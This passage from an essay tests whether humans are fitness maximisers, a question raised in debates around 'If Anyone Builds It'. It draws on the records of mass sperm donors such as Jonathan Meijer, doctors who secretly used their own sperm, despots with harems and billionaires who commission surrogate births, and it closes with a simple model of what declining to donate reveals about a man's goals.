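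The error can also go the other way, because a man who wants the money can find a more dignified motive on a bank's own website. European Sperm Bank's *Our sperm donors* lists leaving a mark on the world among its donors' most common reasons. A donor may also be wrong about why he donated. So it matters that so few bank donors try to have more children elsewhere. That evidence doesn't depend on how well donors understand themselves, though it does depend on their telling the truth about where they have donated.

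### How many exceptions there could be

British clinics recruit at most about 400 new donors a year from within the country, where about 340,000 boys are born each year. Even if all of these donors wanted to spread their genes, they would make up only about one man in 850. If we count only those who also donate elsewhere, and the London figure of four in 168 is typical, the proportion drops to about one in 36,000. Including men who donate only through websites would raise both proportions.

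This leaves out men who wanted to donate and failed. On the earlier estimate, about one Danish man in twelve eventually applies to Cryos. If passing on their genes were a primary motive for nine in 19 of all applicants, as in the interviews, about one Danish man in 25 would apply with that motive. This estimate is generous because it rests on 19 volunteers and includes men content with a single heir. Such men are exceptions to the claim that people don't care about their genes at all, but only those who would keep wanting more children after the first few are exceptions to the claim that people don't try to maximise their fitness.

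## Donors who set out to have many children

Accepted donors rarely try to have more children elsewhere, but a few men have done so for years. According to step 1 of the argument, someone who values his fitness would behave much as these men do, so they are the best candidates for exceptions to the argument.

The best documented of these donors is Jonathan Jacob Meijer, a Dutch musician and former schoolteacher who started donating in 2007. In April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered him to stop, and the judges put the number of his children at 550 to 600 (Medical Xpress, 2023). A Netflix documentary claimed he had 3,000, but Meijer insists the number is 550, according to Dutch News' *Mass sperm donor ordered to remove videos or face €100,000 fine* (2025).

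### How Meijer had hundreds of children

Much of the detail comes from Stichting Donorkind, a Dutch foundation for donor-conceived people, which has sued Meijer twice. Its first writ, *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2023), gives only one side of the case but quotes his interviews and messages.

Between 2007 and 2017 Meijer had at least 102 children through eleven Dutch clinics. Professional guidelines allowed 25 children per donor, and donors had to declare that they weren't donating anywhere else. Meijer told a newspaper that if a clinic asked about other donations, you just said no, and that when he had finished at one clinic he went on to the next. From at least 2015 to 2018 he was also a donor at Cryos under the false name Ruud, and travelled to Copenhagen for four days each month.

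Meijer guessed that Cryos had produced 40 or 50 children from his sperm. Stichting Donorkind puts the number at about 450, based on 200 donations, 15 straws of sperm per donation and a 15 per cent chance that a straw leads to a child. The calculation assumes that recipients used every straw, so the true figure could be far lower. The bank's director confirmed that Meijer had children in several countries but would not say how many.

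He also advertised on websites and in Facebook groups in several languages, under various names, and ran two of the groups himself. Usually the recipient paid for his travel and a test for infections, he produced a sample at her home or a hotel, and she inseminated herself. One woman found him in December 2010 under the name Maarten. He told her he had two healthy donor children, and when she asked how many families he wanted to help, he said five, according to Stichting Donorkind's second writ, *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2025).

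The court found that Meijer had deliberately misinformed parents about the number of his children, the German broadcaster DW reported in *Dutch court orders sperm donor to stop after 550 children*. The court banned him from donating to new parents and from advertising. He faces a fine of up to €100,000 each time he breaks the order, according to a later DW report. Stichting Donorkind alleges that he still donates to families who ask him.

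His own counts are not very reliable. In February 2021 he said that he kept track of every birth and had exactly 250 children. By June he was saying 350. An increase of 100 in four months would mean 25 births a month, but 550 children over 16 years comes to about three a month. He certainly has hundreds of children, though, because Dutch mothers had independently traced 287 of them by the time of the first lawsuit.

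### What Meijer seems to have wanted

Meijer argued in court that he was acting in the interest of people who wanted children and not in his own, according to the legal news site Above the Law (2023). He had already told the New York Times that he became a donor "not for any numbers but out of love", a remark quoted in BioEdge's *Spreading genes far and wide* (2025). In 2021 he told the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant that he had wanted to do something for others and liked the idea of the families getting to know one another, but he agreed that an urge to reproduce also played a part. He thought all donors liked the idea of having more offspring.

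A wish to help explains his donations better than it explains his lies. He admitted that he would not have been chosen as a donor if he had been completely honest. But a woman who turned him down could probably have found another donor, so his lies mostly changed who the father was, not whether she had a baby. Lying therefore makes more sense if he wanted descendants than if he only wanted her to have a baby. It would also make sense if he wanted to be the one she was grateful to.

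Sex explains very little, because he usually didn't have sex with the recipients. Money may have mattered at Cryos, but when he donated privately he mostly asked only for expenses. Attention explains his later years better than his earlier ones. Before the New York Times named him in 2021, he used aliases and understated how many children he had. Since then he has posted hundreds of videos, many of them about being a donor, and has written that he hopes the children will become his "biggest fans". In February 2025 the court ordered him to remove videos aimed at the children and their parents.

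In his videos, he also expresses something close to a wish for descendants. He wants people to live in tribes, which he defines as groups of blood relatives who "share the same DNA", and he thinks modern families are too small. He calls evolution a fable, so he can hardly be aiming at inclusive fitness under that name, but he could still want as many descendants as possible without accepting any theory of why people might want them.

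But Meijer was willing to give up descendants for other things. In 2021 he said he would consider stopping only if he found a partner. (He already had one, according to Stichting Donorkind, and the relationship lasted until 2022.) A fitness maximiser would not stop for a partner, because Meijer averaged about 34 children a year and no one woman could have that many. He has also said that he dreams of a large family of his own, and in 2010 he told the woman who knew him as Maarten that being a donor was no real substitute for one. In a 2024 video he said that having so many children made it easier to keep his distance, because with only a few he would lie awake missing them.

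Meijer probably wanted many genetic children, and much more than most men do. In the earlier inequality, his *w* stayed well above zero after the first few hundred children, but other things could still outweigh it. He also wanted company and admiration.

### Why a high count doesn't show a motive

The Star described a sperm donor with at least 197 children, some of whom inherited a harmful variant of TP53, a gene that normally helps prevent cancer. No one has reported that he tried to have so many. He donated through European Sperm Bank, and the number of children a bank donor has depends mostly on the bank and its customers.

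On the foundation's figures for Cryos, each donation could lead to 15 × 0.15 = 2.25 children if recipients used every straw, so a man could have 197 children from about 88 donations, or less than two years of weekly visits. Two students could donate over the same period for the same money, and one might have five children while the other had two hundred because more women liked his profile.

Some donors learn only years later how many children they have. Wendy Kramer, who founded an American registry that connects donors with their children, has met men who were shocked to find that they had more than 200, according to *The Morality of Sperm Donation*. These men can't have been aiming for that number, though some may have been pleased by it.

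Clinics can also exceed a limit without the donor's knowledge. Dijksterhuis, ten Oever and colleagues (2025) reported in *Regulering in Nederland van massadonatie in internationale context* that when the Netherlands combined its clinics' records, it found 85 donors with more than 25 children each. Some had donated at several clinics, as Meijer did. In other cases, mothers wanted a second or third child by the same donor, and a Dutch television programme accused one clinic of deliberately allowing 25 families per donor instead of 25 children. Dijksterhuis and colleagues add that clinics have regularly used donors' sperm too often or for too long without the donors' consent.

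To learn about a donor's motives, we need to know what he himself did to have more children. The clearest sign is whether he stops donating when a clinic no longer needs him, as most donors do, or goes to another clinic, as Meijer did.

### New limits on donors

Scandals like these led the Netherlands to change its law on 1 April 2025. Clinics may now use one man's sperm for at most 12 mothers, and before each treatment a clinic must reserve one of the donor's 12 places in a national register. Because all Dutch clinics share the register, a man can no longer get round the limit by donating at several of them.

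The register doesn't count children born abroad. Dijksterhuis and colleagues point out that a Danish donor could have children in dozens of families elsewhere before a Dutch clinic starts using his sperm, and that about three quarters of the donor sperm used in the Netherlands comes from other countries. The Dutch government argued for a single European maximum, but the proposal failed. In June 2025 the board of the Dutch gynaecologists' association called on clinics to stop using sperm from foreign banks, which it wants to replace with a national donor bank.

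Experts disagree on what an international limit should be. In 2015, a European working group suggested a limit of between 10 and 100 families per donor. The group based the higher figure only on the risk that half-siblings would unknowingly have children together, and for the lower one it also considered how a child might feel about having many half-siblings.

A limit like the Dutch one of 12 families per donor would not discourage an honest fitness maximiser from applying, since two children per family would still give him 24. But it would make mass donors' motives clearer. If banks could no longer use one man's sperm hundreds of times, a man with hundreds of children would almost certainly have gone out of his way to have them. He would probably have done so privately, because the Dutch law does not cover men who find recipients online.

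### Robert Albon, or "Joe Donor"

Robert Albon is an American who has worked as a private donor since 2013 and moved to England in 2020. He calls himself Joe Donor and says he has more than 180 children worldwide. Sir Andrew McFarlane, the head of the family courts in England and Wales, called this claim "uncorroborated" in an April 2026 judgment, *RN (Paternity: Unregulated Sperm Donor)* (McFarlane, 2026). An earlier judge, Mr Justice Poole, knew the details of six women in England and Wales who had carried Albon's children.

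Albon sends sperm by post, delivers it in person or has sex with the woman, whichever she prefers. Poole found that he would do so for "just about anyone who asks", the Progress Educational Trust reported. He doesn't look into how well a woman could bring up a child, and told the court that this was not his concern. In the case before McFarlane, he had asked the couple to let him know about the birth. According to a headline in The Sun quoted by The Transparency Project, he has met only 60 of his children and is "always ready for more".

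All this is consistent with wanting as many descendants as possible, but also with running a business. The couple paid him £100 for a first donation, which failed, and gave him a £150 gift card for a second. Poole concluded that Albon was a sole trader who distributed sperm for profit and disguised his fees as "expenses" and "opportunity cost". A trader, like a fitness maximiser, has little reason to turn customers away. He may also be attracted by sex with some of the recipients, and his television appearances suggest that he enjoys being famous for how many children he has fathered.

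Albon could take payment and still want descendants, since a man who donates full-time needs an income. His behaviour in court is better evidence against such a wish. He has repeatedly asked judges to declare him the father of children whose mothers had understood that he would play no part in the children's lives. A declaration gives him no extra descendants, and the publicity warns off other women. A man who wanted as many children as possible would protect his reputation as a donor who makes no demands. In 2023 another judge found that Albon had brought such a case mainly to strengthen his immigration position. Poole thought Albon had probably done the same again, according to Today's Family Lawyer's *Self-styled “Joe Donor” loses high court bid for access to children*.

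By his own count, Albon has also slowed down, from about 21 children a year to about 8. He claimed 150 children in October 2020, after about seven years of donating, and 180 in August 2024. The pandemic and the court cases could explain the drop, but he may have made up the figures. Either way, his record is weaker evidence of a wish for descendants than Meijer's, because money, sex and a visa can explain most of it.

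### Pavel Durov pays for treatment

Pavel Durov, the Russian-born founder of the messaging app Telegram, needed any payment from a clinic less than either man did. In July 2024 he wrote that he had "just" been told he had over 100 biological children, according to DW's *Who is Telegram's billionaire founder Pavel Durov?*. The number comes from Durov, who says he got it from the clinic. He also has six children with three partners.

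By his account, Durov didn't set out to have so many children. He first donated around 2010 to help a friend have a child. According to Quartz's *Telegram's CEO will leave his multi-billion-dollar fortune to his 100-plus children*, the head of the clinic then told him he was "high-quality donor material" and had a civic duty to help more couples. Meijer kept track of every birth, whereas Durov seems to have learned his total more than a decade after he began. Durov's first hundred children are therefore little evidence that he wanted many.

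Durov and AltraVita, a fertility clinic in Moscow, later offered to pay for IVF for women under 38, but only if they used his sperm, according to the Progress Educational Trust. This is an exception to the price claim, because he offered to pay for women to use his sperm. If he had only wanted to help them have children, he would have let them choose their donor.

It is less clear whether women still get the treatment free. The clinic said in the summer of 2026 that the programme was still running, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Программа ЭКО с биоматериалом Павла Дурова продолжает действовать в Москве*. A few days later the tabloid Life.ru reported in *С петербурженки потребовали полмиллиона за «бесплатное» ЭКО со «спермой Дурова»* (2026) that the clinic had told a woman who had signed up that the offer had ended and the full price was nearly half a million roubles (several thousand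 dollars).

In June 2025 Durov announced that all his children, including those from his donations, would have the same rights to his estate. Fortune (2025) put his wealth at $13.9 billion, or about $131 million for each of at least 106 children. Most fathers would favour the children they know, but Durov's will gives the same share to children he doesn't know. Each child also counts equally toward his inclusive fitness. However, he gave fairness as his reason and said he didn't want his children to tear each other apart after his death.

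A fitness maximiser would have spent the money on having more children. If a course of IVF costs $10,000 and one course in four leads to a baby, one child's $131 million share of the estate would pay for about 13,000 courses and produce more than 3,000 children. Inheriting that much may lead an heir to have a larger family, but not thousands of children larger. Durov might struggle to find so many willing women, but he could offer the treatment in more than one city and pay the women. He seems to like having many children and to think well of his genes, as some of the "Nobel" bank's donors did, but he has not used most of his opportunities to have more.

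### Wanting to beat the competition

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even the keenest donors care about their genes. In the online resources for If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that some people who try to spread their genes as widely as possible may really want the feeling of "beating out the competition". They suggest that if parents one day began having children without DNA, such men might compete to have the most of them.

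There is some evidence that mass donors compete to father the most children. De Volkskrant attributes this claim to Stichting Donorkind. A member of Donor Offspring Europe told the New York Times that some men travel around Europe trying to have as many children as they can. She put this down to vanity, saying they want to be told "they're a great guy and everybody wants them".

The conjecture fits Albon, who advertises his total, better than it fits the younger Meijer, who hid his. Telling people he had two children would have made it hard for Meijer to win a contest, unless he only cared about impressing a few rivals who knew the truth. The conjecture doesn't fit Durov's early donations at all if he really wasn't counting.

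We could tell a competitor from a man who wants descendants even before children without DNA are possible. Suppose a clinic privately tells a donor that it mixed up labels years ago, so 100 of the children everyone credits to him are another man's. He has lost 100 descendants but will keep his place in the ranking if he says nothing. A man who wanted only to win would be relieved that nobody else knew, while a man who wanted descendants would be upset and might start donating again to replace them. Nobody has reported such a case, but a donor's reaction to one would be better evidence of what he wants than the number of children he has fathered.

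Without some test of this kind, someone could use the conjecture to explain away any man who pursues descendants by saying that he really wants to win. The conjecture is more useful as a reminder that the same behaviour can come from a desire for status, which is one of the ordinary proxies for fitness.

### A few men among billions

Some people take these men as proof that evolution can produce minds that seek fitness. Jacob Cannell, for example, used them as evidence against the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. If even one of them sincerely wants as many descendants as possible, the claim that no human could want this is false. Meijer may well be such a man, although he would give up this goal for some other things.

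These donors also strengthen the sperm-bank argument by showing that a man can have hundreds of children by donating. Otherwise, we might suspect that the obstacles were too great even for a man who badly wanted to. Meijer, who trained as a teacher and had no great wealth, did it by lying. An honest man would have had to settle for a few dozen, but most men don't try to have even one child this way.

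The usual answer to Cannell is that the argument was always about people in general. Pinker made an exception for a few "weirdos", and If Anyone Builds It makes a similar one, on the ground that people have "all sorts of preferences". Dutch figures suggest that such exceptions are rare. De Volkskrant reported that three mass donors besides Meijer were active in the Netherlands. The country has roughly seven million adult men, so these four are fewer than one in a million. Even if the true number were 100 times higher, they would make up about one man in 17,500.

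The small number of such donors suggests that natural selection did not build a wish for many children into people as it built hunger or the sex drive. Among billions of people, some will devote their lives to almost anything. A man can come to want hundreds of children because of religion, vanity or a theory about tribes, so the existence of a few such donors does not show that evolution tends to produce the wish.

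Mass donation could in principle make the wish for many children more common. If the wish were partly genetic, a man with 550 children would pass it on far more often than a man with an ordinary family would pass on his genes. But low demand for donor sperm would keep the effect small, since only about one British baby in 190 is conceived with it. If every donor carried a single copy of a gene for wanting many descendants, and half of his children inherited it, donation would add carriers equal to about 0.25% of births in each generation. The gene would then take about 40 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to reach one person in ten.

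## Fertility doctors, rulers and rich men who faced few limits

An ordinary man can reasonably say that a sperm bank would probably reject him, or that he would rather spend his time on other things. If these obstacles are what stop men from donating, men who don't face them should behave differently. Fertility doctors have been able to use their own sperm without asking anyone. Despots could keep hundreds of women. Billionaires can now have as many children as they like by paying surrogates, women who carry a baby for someone else.

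### Doctors who used their own sperm

Before home DNA tests, a dishonest fertility doctor had an almost ideal way to have descendants by secretly using his own sperm to treat patients. He did not have to pass screening, his patients couldn't turn him down because they didn't know he was the donor, and they paid him for the treatment.

Donald Cline, an Indianapolis fertility doctor, secretly inseminated patients with his own sperm in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have since linked him to more than 90 children. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by lying to investigators and received a suspended sentence. Jan Karbaat ran a clinic near Rotterdam until 2009. In 2019, two years after he died, DNA tests confirmed that he had fathered 49 people conceived there. In 1992 a Virginia jury convicted Cecil Jacobson of 52 counts of fraud and perjury. Tests had linked him to at least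 15 children, and prosecutors suspected there were as many as 75.

Convenience is a more plausible motive for Cline and Jacobson than the one they both gave, that they wanted to help women have babies. Clinics then often used fresh sperm, which had to be ready at the right hour, and the doctor was always there and didn't need paying. A doctor who only wanted to help could have found another donor, or at least told the patient whose sperm he was using. Karbaat seems to have cared more about spreading his genes. A woman conceived at his clinic confronted him before he died. She said he considered himself healthy and intelligent and thought it noble to share his genes with the world.

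Jacobson's other fraud is hard to reconcile with a wish for descendants. He gave patients hormone injections that produced positive pregnancy tests, told them they were pregnant, and later told them the foetus had died. A woman who believes she is pregnant stops trying to conceive, so if she was a patient he might have inseminated, he was wasting months in which she could have conceived his child.

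Shoshannah Tekofsky had told Soares that some parents she knew did pursue fitness, and she defended that view in an essay, *Some humans are fitness maximizers*. In the discussion below it, she gave the example of a fertility doctor who used his own sperm. The writer Gwern replied that none of these doctors had come close to maximising their fitness, since none had lobbied or bribed other doctors to use him as their only donor. As far as Gwern knew, none had spent any money on having more offspring either, though a doctor might save a few million dollars over a career, enough to pay for a dozen surrogate births. Gwern added that incompetence was no excuse, since they only had to pay someone.

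The surrogacy test is a little unfair to a doctor who was still practising. He had no reason to pay for surrogacy when he could father another child for free at his next appointment, and surrogacy was hardly available in the 1970s. It is a better test of a retired doctor with savings. Tekofsky also pointed out that approaching colleagues might have exposed the scheme. But a doctor could have donated to a distant sperm bank like anyone else without arousing suspicion.

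We could learn more from how often a doctor used his own sperm when a patient needed a donor. Cline said he did so only when no other sample was available. If so, he repeatedly passed up chances to have more genetic children with almost no effort, and his *w*, the trouble he would accept for one more genetic child, must have been close to zero. His claim is hard to trust, though, given what he had told investigators.

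Another commenter on *Some humans are fitness maximizers* said that a real maximiser would meet or fake every requirement for donors and donate as often as possible under a dozen false identities, each with a different ancestry to appeal to different women. He would break into laboratories and replace other men's sperm with his own. Most importantly, he would start on the day he learned that this was possible. Jonathan Meijer did some of this when he used aliases and travelled to Copenhagen. The commenter wondered whether any of the doctors had chosen the profession for this purpose or had only noticed the opportunity later, and supposed we would never know.

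The same commenter suggested a simpler test, which is to tell a man who has unprotected sex with a different woman every night that he would have far more babies by saving his sperm for a clinic. If he gives up sex at once, his motivation is flawless, even though he hadn't thought of the clinic himself. The commenter doubted that any of the supposed maximisers would agree to give up sex.

The doctors who never used their own sperm are evidence too. They presumably thought, rightly, that it would be a terrible thing to do to a patient. A fitness maximiser would have worried only about getting caught, which was unlikely at the time. These doctors therefore valued their patients' trust, or their own good conduct, above having many more children.

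### Despots and their harems

Yudkowsky and Soares use rulers as evidence in the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It*, claiming that most tyrants "didn't even attempt" to use their power to have thousands of children. But the anthropologist Laura Betzig, who with Paul Turke had predicted that people would maximise their reproductive success, compared many societies in *Despotism and Differential Reproduction* (1986) and found that men with more despotic power tended to keep more women.

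A large harem doesn't guarantee many children. Borgerhoff Mulder (2024), in *Bateman’s Principles and the Study of Evolutionary Demography*, reports that for both sexes, success in finding mates is associated with a range of good and bad reproductive outcomes. But genetic research cited by the biologists Elisabeth Oberzaucher and Karl Grammer traces about 8 per cent of Asian men to Genghis Khan and his male relatives.

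The most famous example of a ruler with many children is Moulay Ismail, emperor of Morocco from 1672 to 1727. Guinness long credited him with 888 children and later raised its estimate to 1,042, according to Neuroanthropology's *The man with 1000 children* (2019). Some researchers have doubted that a man could have so many. In *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014) used a computer simulation to check whether it was possible.

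Oberzaucher and Grammer started from a report by Dominique Busnot, a French diplomat who visited Morocco in 1704. He wrote that the emperor had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Midwives suffocated the concubines' daughters at birth, so they added the expected number of daughters and estimated that he fathered about 1,171 children in 32 years.

The simulation starts each of the 504 women on a random day of her cycle and removes her from the harem for 18 months when she becomes pregnant. It allows for miscarriages, deaths in early childhood, and the decline of the emperor's sperm with age. It also assumes he avoided women during menstruation and was somewhat more attracted to them near ovulation. Oberzaucher and Grammer ran it with three published models of how the chance of conception varies over the cycle.

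| Model of conception | Times a day he needed to have sex | Harem size beyond which more women add no children |
|---|---|---|
| Wilcox-Weinberg | 1.43 | about 70 |
| Barrett-Marshall | 1.63 | about 65 |
| Jöchle | 0.83 | about 110 |

The lowest daily figure is the least trustworthy. It comes from data on German soldiers' wives who saw their husbands briefly during the world wars, and on women who became pregnant after rape. Jöchle concluded from these data that rare sex and strong emotion might trigger ovulation. Oberzaucher and Grammer think this may have applied to the concubines. The other two models are based on ordinary couples and require the emperor to have had nearly twice as much sex, between about 17,000 and 19,000 times in 32 years. That is possible, but the simulation can't show whether he did, and the count of 600 sons depends on Busnot.

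If Busnot was right, Moulay Ismail had about 37 children a year, while Meijer averaged about 34 by donating sperm. An emperor who had to father every child through sex was near the limit of what a man could do, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect too much when they ask why tyrants did not try for thousands. Their point is stronger for modern dictators, who could order their countries' clinics to use their sperm. No well-known case exists of a dictator doing this.

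### Why a harem is a poor test of what a man wants

Unlike a sperm bank, a harem offers a man sex, variety and a display of power as well as children, so a ruler who didn't care about descendants would have behaved much like one who did. Betzig's evidence about rulers therefore supports Alexander's claim that people's behaviour served their genes fairly well over history, but it doesn't show whether the rulers were motivated by a desire for descendants or by the proxies that Pinker lists.

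Moulay Ismail let midwives kill his concubines' daughters, which a fitness maximiser would not have done. By Oberzaucher and Grammer's estimate, he fathered more than 500 daughters, nearly all of them by concubines. A daughter carried as many of his genes as a son, and even if his sons could expect more children, he could easily have afforded to raise the girls too. Losing a baby may have made the mother available again sooner, but he gained nothing from that because he already had at least four times as many women as he could use.

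If 65 to 110 women were enough, the other 400 or so in his harem added no children. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have kept them to stop other men from having children with them. This could in principle raise his share of the next generation, but removing 400 women from a whole country's population would hardly change it. He probably kept them for status or variety, or because he could.

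Busnot also reported that the emperor punished women suspected of adultery by strangling them or having them mutilated. A fitness maximiser would have reason to guard women who might bear his children, but the emperor also punished former concubines, who had to leave the harem at 30. He would have no more children with them, so their affairs did not reduce his number of descendants, and jealousy explains his behaviour better.

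### Rich men who pay surrogates

Surrogacy resembles sperm donation more than a harem does, because it lets a man have children without sex. He supplies sperm, a clinic fertilises a donor's eggs with it, and a surrogate carries the embryo. The main difference from sperm donation is that he usually becomes the child's legal father.

Mitsutoki Shigeta, the son of a wealthy Japanese entrepreneur, began having children through surrogates in his early twenties. In 2014 the Thai police raided a Bangkok flat and found nine babies and nine nannies, according to the Macau Daily Times. In 2018 a court awarded him sole parental rights to 13 children. Dawn's *Japanese tycoon gains custody of 13 children born to Thai surrogates* (2018) quotes an official who put the total at 19, including children in Cambodia and Japan, while the Press Herald reports 17, plus two born to surrogates in India.

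The Progress Educational Trust reported that Shigeta said he simply wanted a large family to inherit his wealth. The founder of an agency he had used told reporters in 2014 that he had talked about having 10 to 15 babies a year for as long as he lived. That sounds much more like a wish for descendants, though she also said he hoped his children would vote for him.

Shigeta could certainly have afforded more children. The 17 babies included four sets of twins, so there were 13 pregnancies. At the highest reported fee of $12,500 per surrogate, he would have paid the women about $160,000, or about 5 per cent of his yearly income of over $3 million. Clinics and nannies would have added a good deal more. The scandal, rather than the expense, seems to have stopped him in Thailand. His case helped persuade the country to ban commercial surrogacy for foreigners, according to the BBC's *Mitsutoki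 Shigeta*.

Some richer men have since gone to the United States for surrogacy, which is illegal in China. *The Chinese trend of buying babies abroad* (Marsden, 2026) cites a survey suggesting that nearly a third of babies born to American surrogates between 2014 and 2020 were for foreign parents, over 40 per cent of them from China. Most of these parents want an ordinary number of children, but *The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025) reports that a few wanted dozens or even hundreds, at up to $200,000 each. The owner of one Californian agency had helped to fill an order for 100 children, which the client had spread over several agencies. Nathan Zhang, who runs a chain of fertility clinics, turned away a businessman who wanted more than 200 at once and had no answer when asked how he planned to raise them.

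The best-known of these clients is Xu Bo, who founded a Chinese video-game company. In 2023 he told a Los Angeles judge by video that he hoped to have about 20 American-born children, all boys, to take over his business. Several were already living with nannies in California, but he had not yet met them because he had been busy at work. The judge refused to declare him the legal parent of the children in the case.

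It is uncertain how many children Xu has. His company had said on social media that he had more than 100 through American surrogates. After the Wall Street Journal published Long and colleagues' report, the company accused the newspaper of fabricating information and said that only 12 of the supposed 100 were born in the United States. *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children* (Burleigh, 2026) also reports that accounts linked to Xu had called for "50 high-quality sons" and that an ex-girlfriend put the total at 300, which the company denied.

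Xu's preference for sons is weaker evidence against a wish for descendants than Moulay Ismail's treatment of his daughters, because choosing a male embryo before pregnancy uses the same surrogate and still gives Xu one child. His insistence on becoming the legal father is stronger evidence. He could pay for other women's IVF, as Pavel Durov offered to do, for about $40,000 per child on the costs assumed earlier. For the price of one surrogate birth, he could have five children raised by other people. This would suit a man trying to maximise his fitness, but not one who wants heirs to run his company.

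Other clients also seem to want heirs or influence. Wang Huiwu, an education executive, had ten daughters with American egg donors and hoped to marry them to powerful men, according to people close to his company. Zhang said his richest clients wanted to found "an unstoppable family dynasty". In such plans, the children are partly a means to power, which is only a proxy for fitness.

These men face few practical obstacles. Surrogacy industry guidelines suggest no more than two surrogate pregnancies at a time, but a client who ignores them has little to fear, according to Fudzilla. American courts usually handle surrogacy in private, so one agency may not know about a client's orders elsewhere. CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency* reports that the head of an agency that worked with Xu says he had no idea Xu was building such a large family.

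A couple in Arcadia, near Los Angeles, ran the business that matched them with surrogates, and California requires no special licence for that, as Fortune (2025) reports. The authorities took 21 children from them in 2025, according to CBS News' *Their 21 kids were taken by the state*, and prosecutors have since accused them of child abuse (Scripps News' *California couple arrested on child abuse charges in horrifying surrogacy probe* (2026)). We can't infer from the number of children why the couple wanted them, but the case shows how far people could go before anyone intervened.

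### Women with thousands of children

Surrogacy also removes the old limit on how many children a woman can have. Ben Pace, commenting on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, put that limit at about 50, or one every nine months throughout her fertile years. He pointed out that a woman could now have her eggs removed and persuade or pay other women to carry the babies. He suspected that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way, and a few could have tens of thousands.

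Pace thought a world of fitness maximisers would have a large market in pregnancy. Poor women would spend more than half their lives pregnant for money, and rich women would have thousands of children. The population might be ten to a thousand times larger. Nothing like this happened when the technology arrived, so he concluded that people like many things a little rather than maximising fitness.

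Pace's higher numbers are not yet possible. A woman has hundreds of thousands of immature eggs, but clinics typically collect only about a dozen mature ones at a time. If one egg in ten leads to a baby, 50 children would take about 40 collections. At one collection a month, that is more than three years of unpleasant treatment, and 10,000 children would take about 700 years. But a woman with $10 million to spend on surrogates could have 50 children if she wanted them badly enough, and even five extra children would greatly increase her fitness.

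Tekofsky replied that Pace had ignored the social consequences. A woman who tried this would probably face a severe backlash, as would the surrogates she paid. The law might punish them, and people might shun her children long after her death. Tekofsky compared the likely reaction to people's horror at eugenics or gene-edited babies, and doubted that the plan would work for the vast majority of rich women. She added that some people can see the best course but are too frightened to take it.

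The men's experience partly supports her argument. Shigeta's case led to a ban, a judge turned Xu down, and Senator Rick Scott introduced a bill to stop people from China and some other countries using American surrogates, according to Long and colleagues. But the backlash came only after the men had had many children. It also can't explain why so few rich women have five or six extra children through surrogates, since that would attract little notice.

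Tekofsky was imagining one ambitious woman surrounded by people who would disapprove of her, while Pace was imagining a world in which nearly everyone shared her ambition. People in that world would presumably have built laws and customs around surrogacy, as they have around marriage. The backlash is a good reason for one woman to hold back, but most people would join in it, which suggests that they don't share her goal.

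Tekofsky later withdrew her claim that some humans are fitness maximisers. She had used the term for people who cared about fitness more than most people do, but she accepted that they would still refuse many ways of increasing it.

### How much cost explains

Cost seems to matter. Forbes counted about 3,000 billionaires in 2025. If we take Durov's and Xu's highest claims at face value, at least two billionaires have more than 100 children, or about one in 1,500. De Volkskrant's count of Dutch mass donors implied a rate below one man in a million. So very large families may be roughly a thousand times more common among billionaires, or even more common if other billionaires have kept theirs secret.

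Besides being richer than most men, people who become billionaires tend to be unusually ambitious, and many have a business to pass on. Men with ordinary incomes might therefore not want 100 children even if they could afford them. But some probably would, so we can't assume that everyone who doesn't try to have that many is indifferent to having descendants.

Even so, nearly all billionaires decline. A $200,000 surrogate birth costs a man with $1 billion the same share of his wealth as $100 would cost a household with $500,000. He can hire people to raise the child, or pay for another woman's IVF and leave the child with her. He can have descendants without a sperm bank, so the trouble of donating to one can't explain why he doesn't. He may feel that a child deserves a father who is around, or he may dread the publicity. Those are good reasons, but they show that he cares more about being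 a decent father, or about his reputation, than about having more descendants.

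## What non-donation shows about explicit and implicit goals

What we can infer when a man doesn't do something depends on what he thought he would lose and gain by doing it. So if a billionaire and a student both decline to father extra children, their refusals are different evidence about their goals.

In the earlier inequality, a man expects *n* extra genetic children, values each at *w*, and donates if their total value exceeds his cost *k*. To cover men who donate as well as men who don't, it needs one more term, *b*, for everything else he gets out of donating, such as money or the pleasure of helping. He donates if

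*wn* + *b* > *k*.

If he considers donating and refuses, *w* is at most (*k* − *b*)/*n*. Suppose he puts the cost at $5,000 and expects $3,000 in pay and ten children. His refusal means an extra child is worth no more than $200 to him. He would also refuse if he valued each child at $1, so we can't conclude that he doesn't care at all.

If he donates on the same terms, an extra child is worth at least $200 to him. But if the pay rises to $6,000, his donation shows only that *w* is above −$100, so he could be completely indifferent. This is why paid donors are poor evidence of a wish for descendants. A man who turns down the $6,000 would apparently give something up to prevent those children from existing. David Friedman, who doesn't want unknown parents to bring up his children, may feel this way. We could instead count his dislike as a cost in *k*, but either way, a fitness maximiser wouldn't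 have it.

The limit on *w* varies widely between cases. The average Cryos applicant can expect to spend about 14 hours per child, so at $50 an hour a refusal implies that *w* is at most $700 if he would give up only time. At the British figure of 83 hours, the limit is about $4,150. A surrogate birth may cost a billionaire $200,000, but he will miss the money no more than a comfortable household would miss $100, so his refusal is the strongest evidence of the three. An honest fertility doctor's refusal to use his own sperm secretly is much weaker evidence, because a decent man would refuse to deceive a patient even if he longed for descendants. His not donating openly at another clinic is stronger evidence.

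### Options a man never considers

These limits don't apply to the many men who have never thought about donating, but we can still learn something from a man's failure to look into it. Suppose he thinks there is one chance in ten that he could have ten more children for $5,000 worth of trouble, and that finding out would take an hour, which is worth $30 to him. Looking is worthwhile if

0.1 × (10*w* − 5,000) > 30,

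or in other words if *w* is more than $530. A man who looks and then refuses has a *w* of at most $500, so a man who decides not to look reveals nearly as much. Even if he thinks there is only one chance in 1,000, the limit is $3,500.

A man who has never decided whether to donate sperm may also never have decided whether to look for ways to have more descendants. But if having descendants were his chief goal, he would surely wonder from time to time how he could have more.

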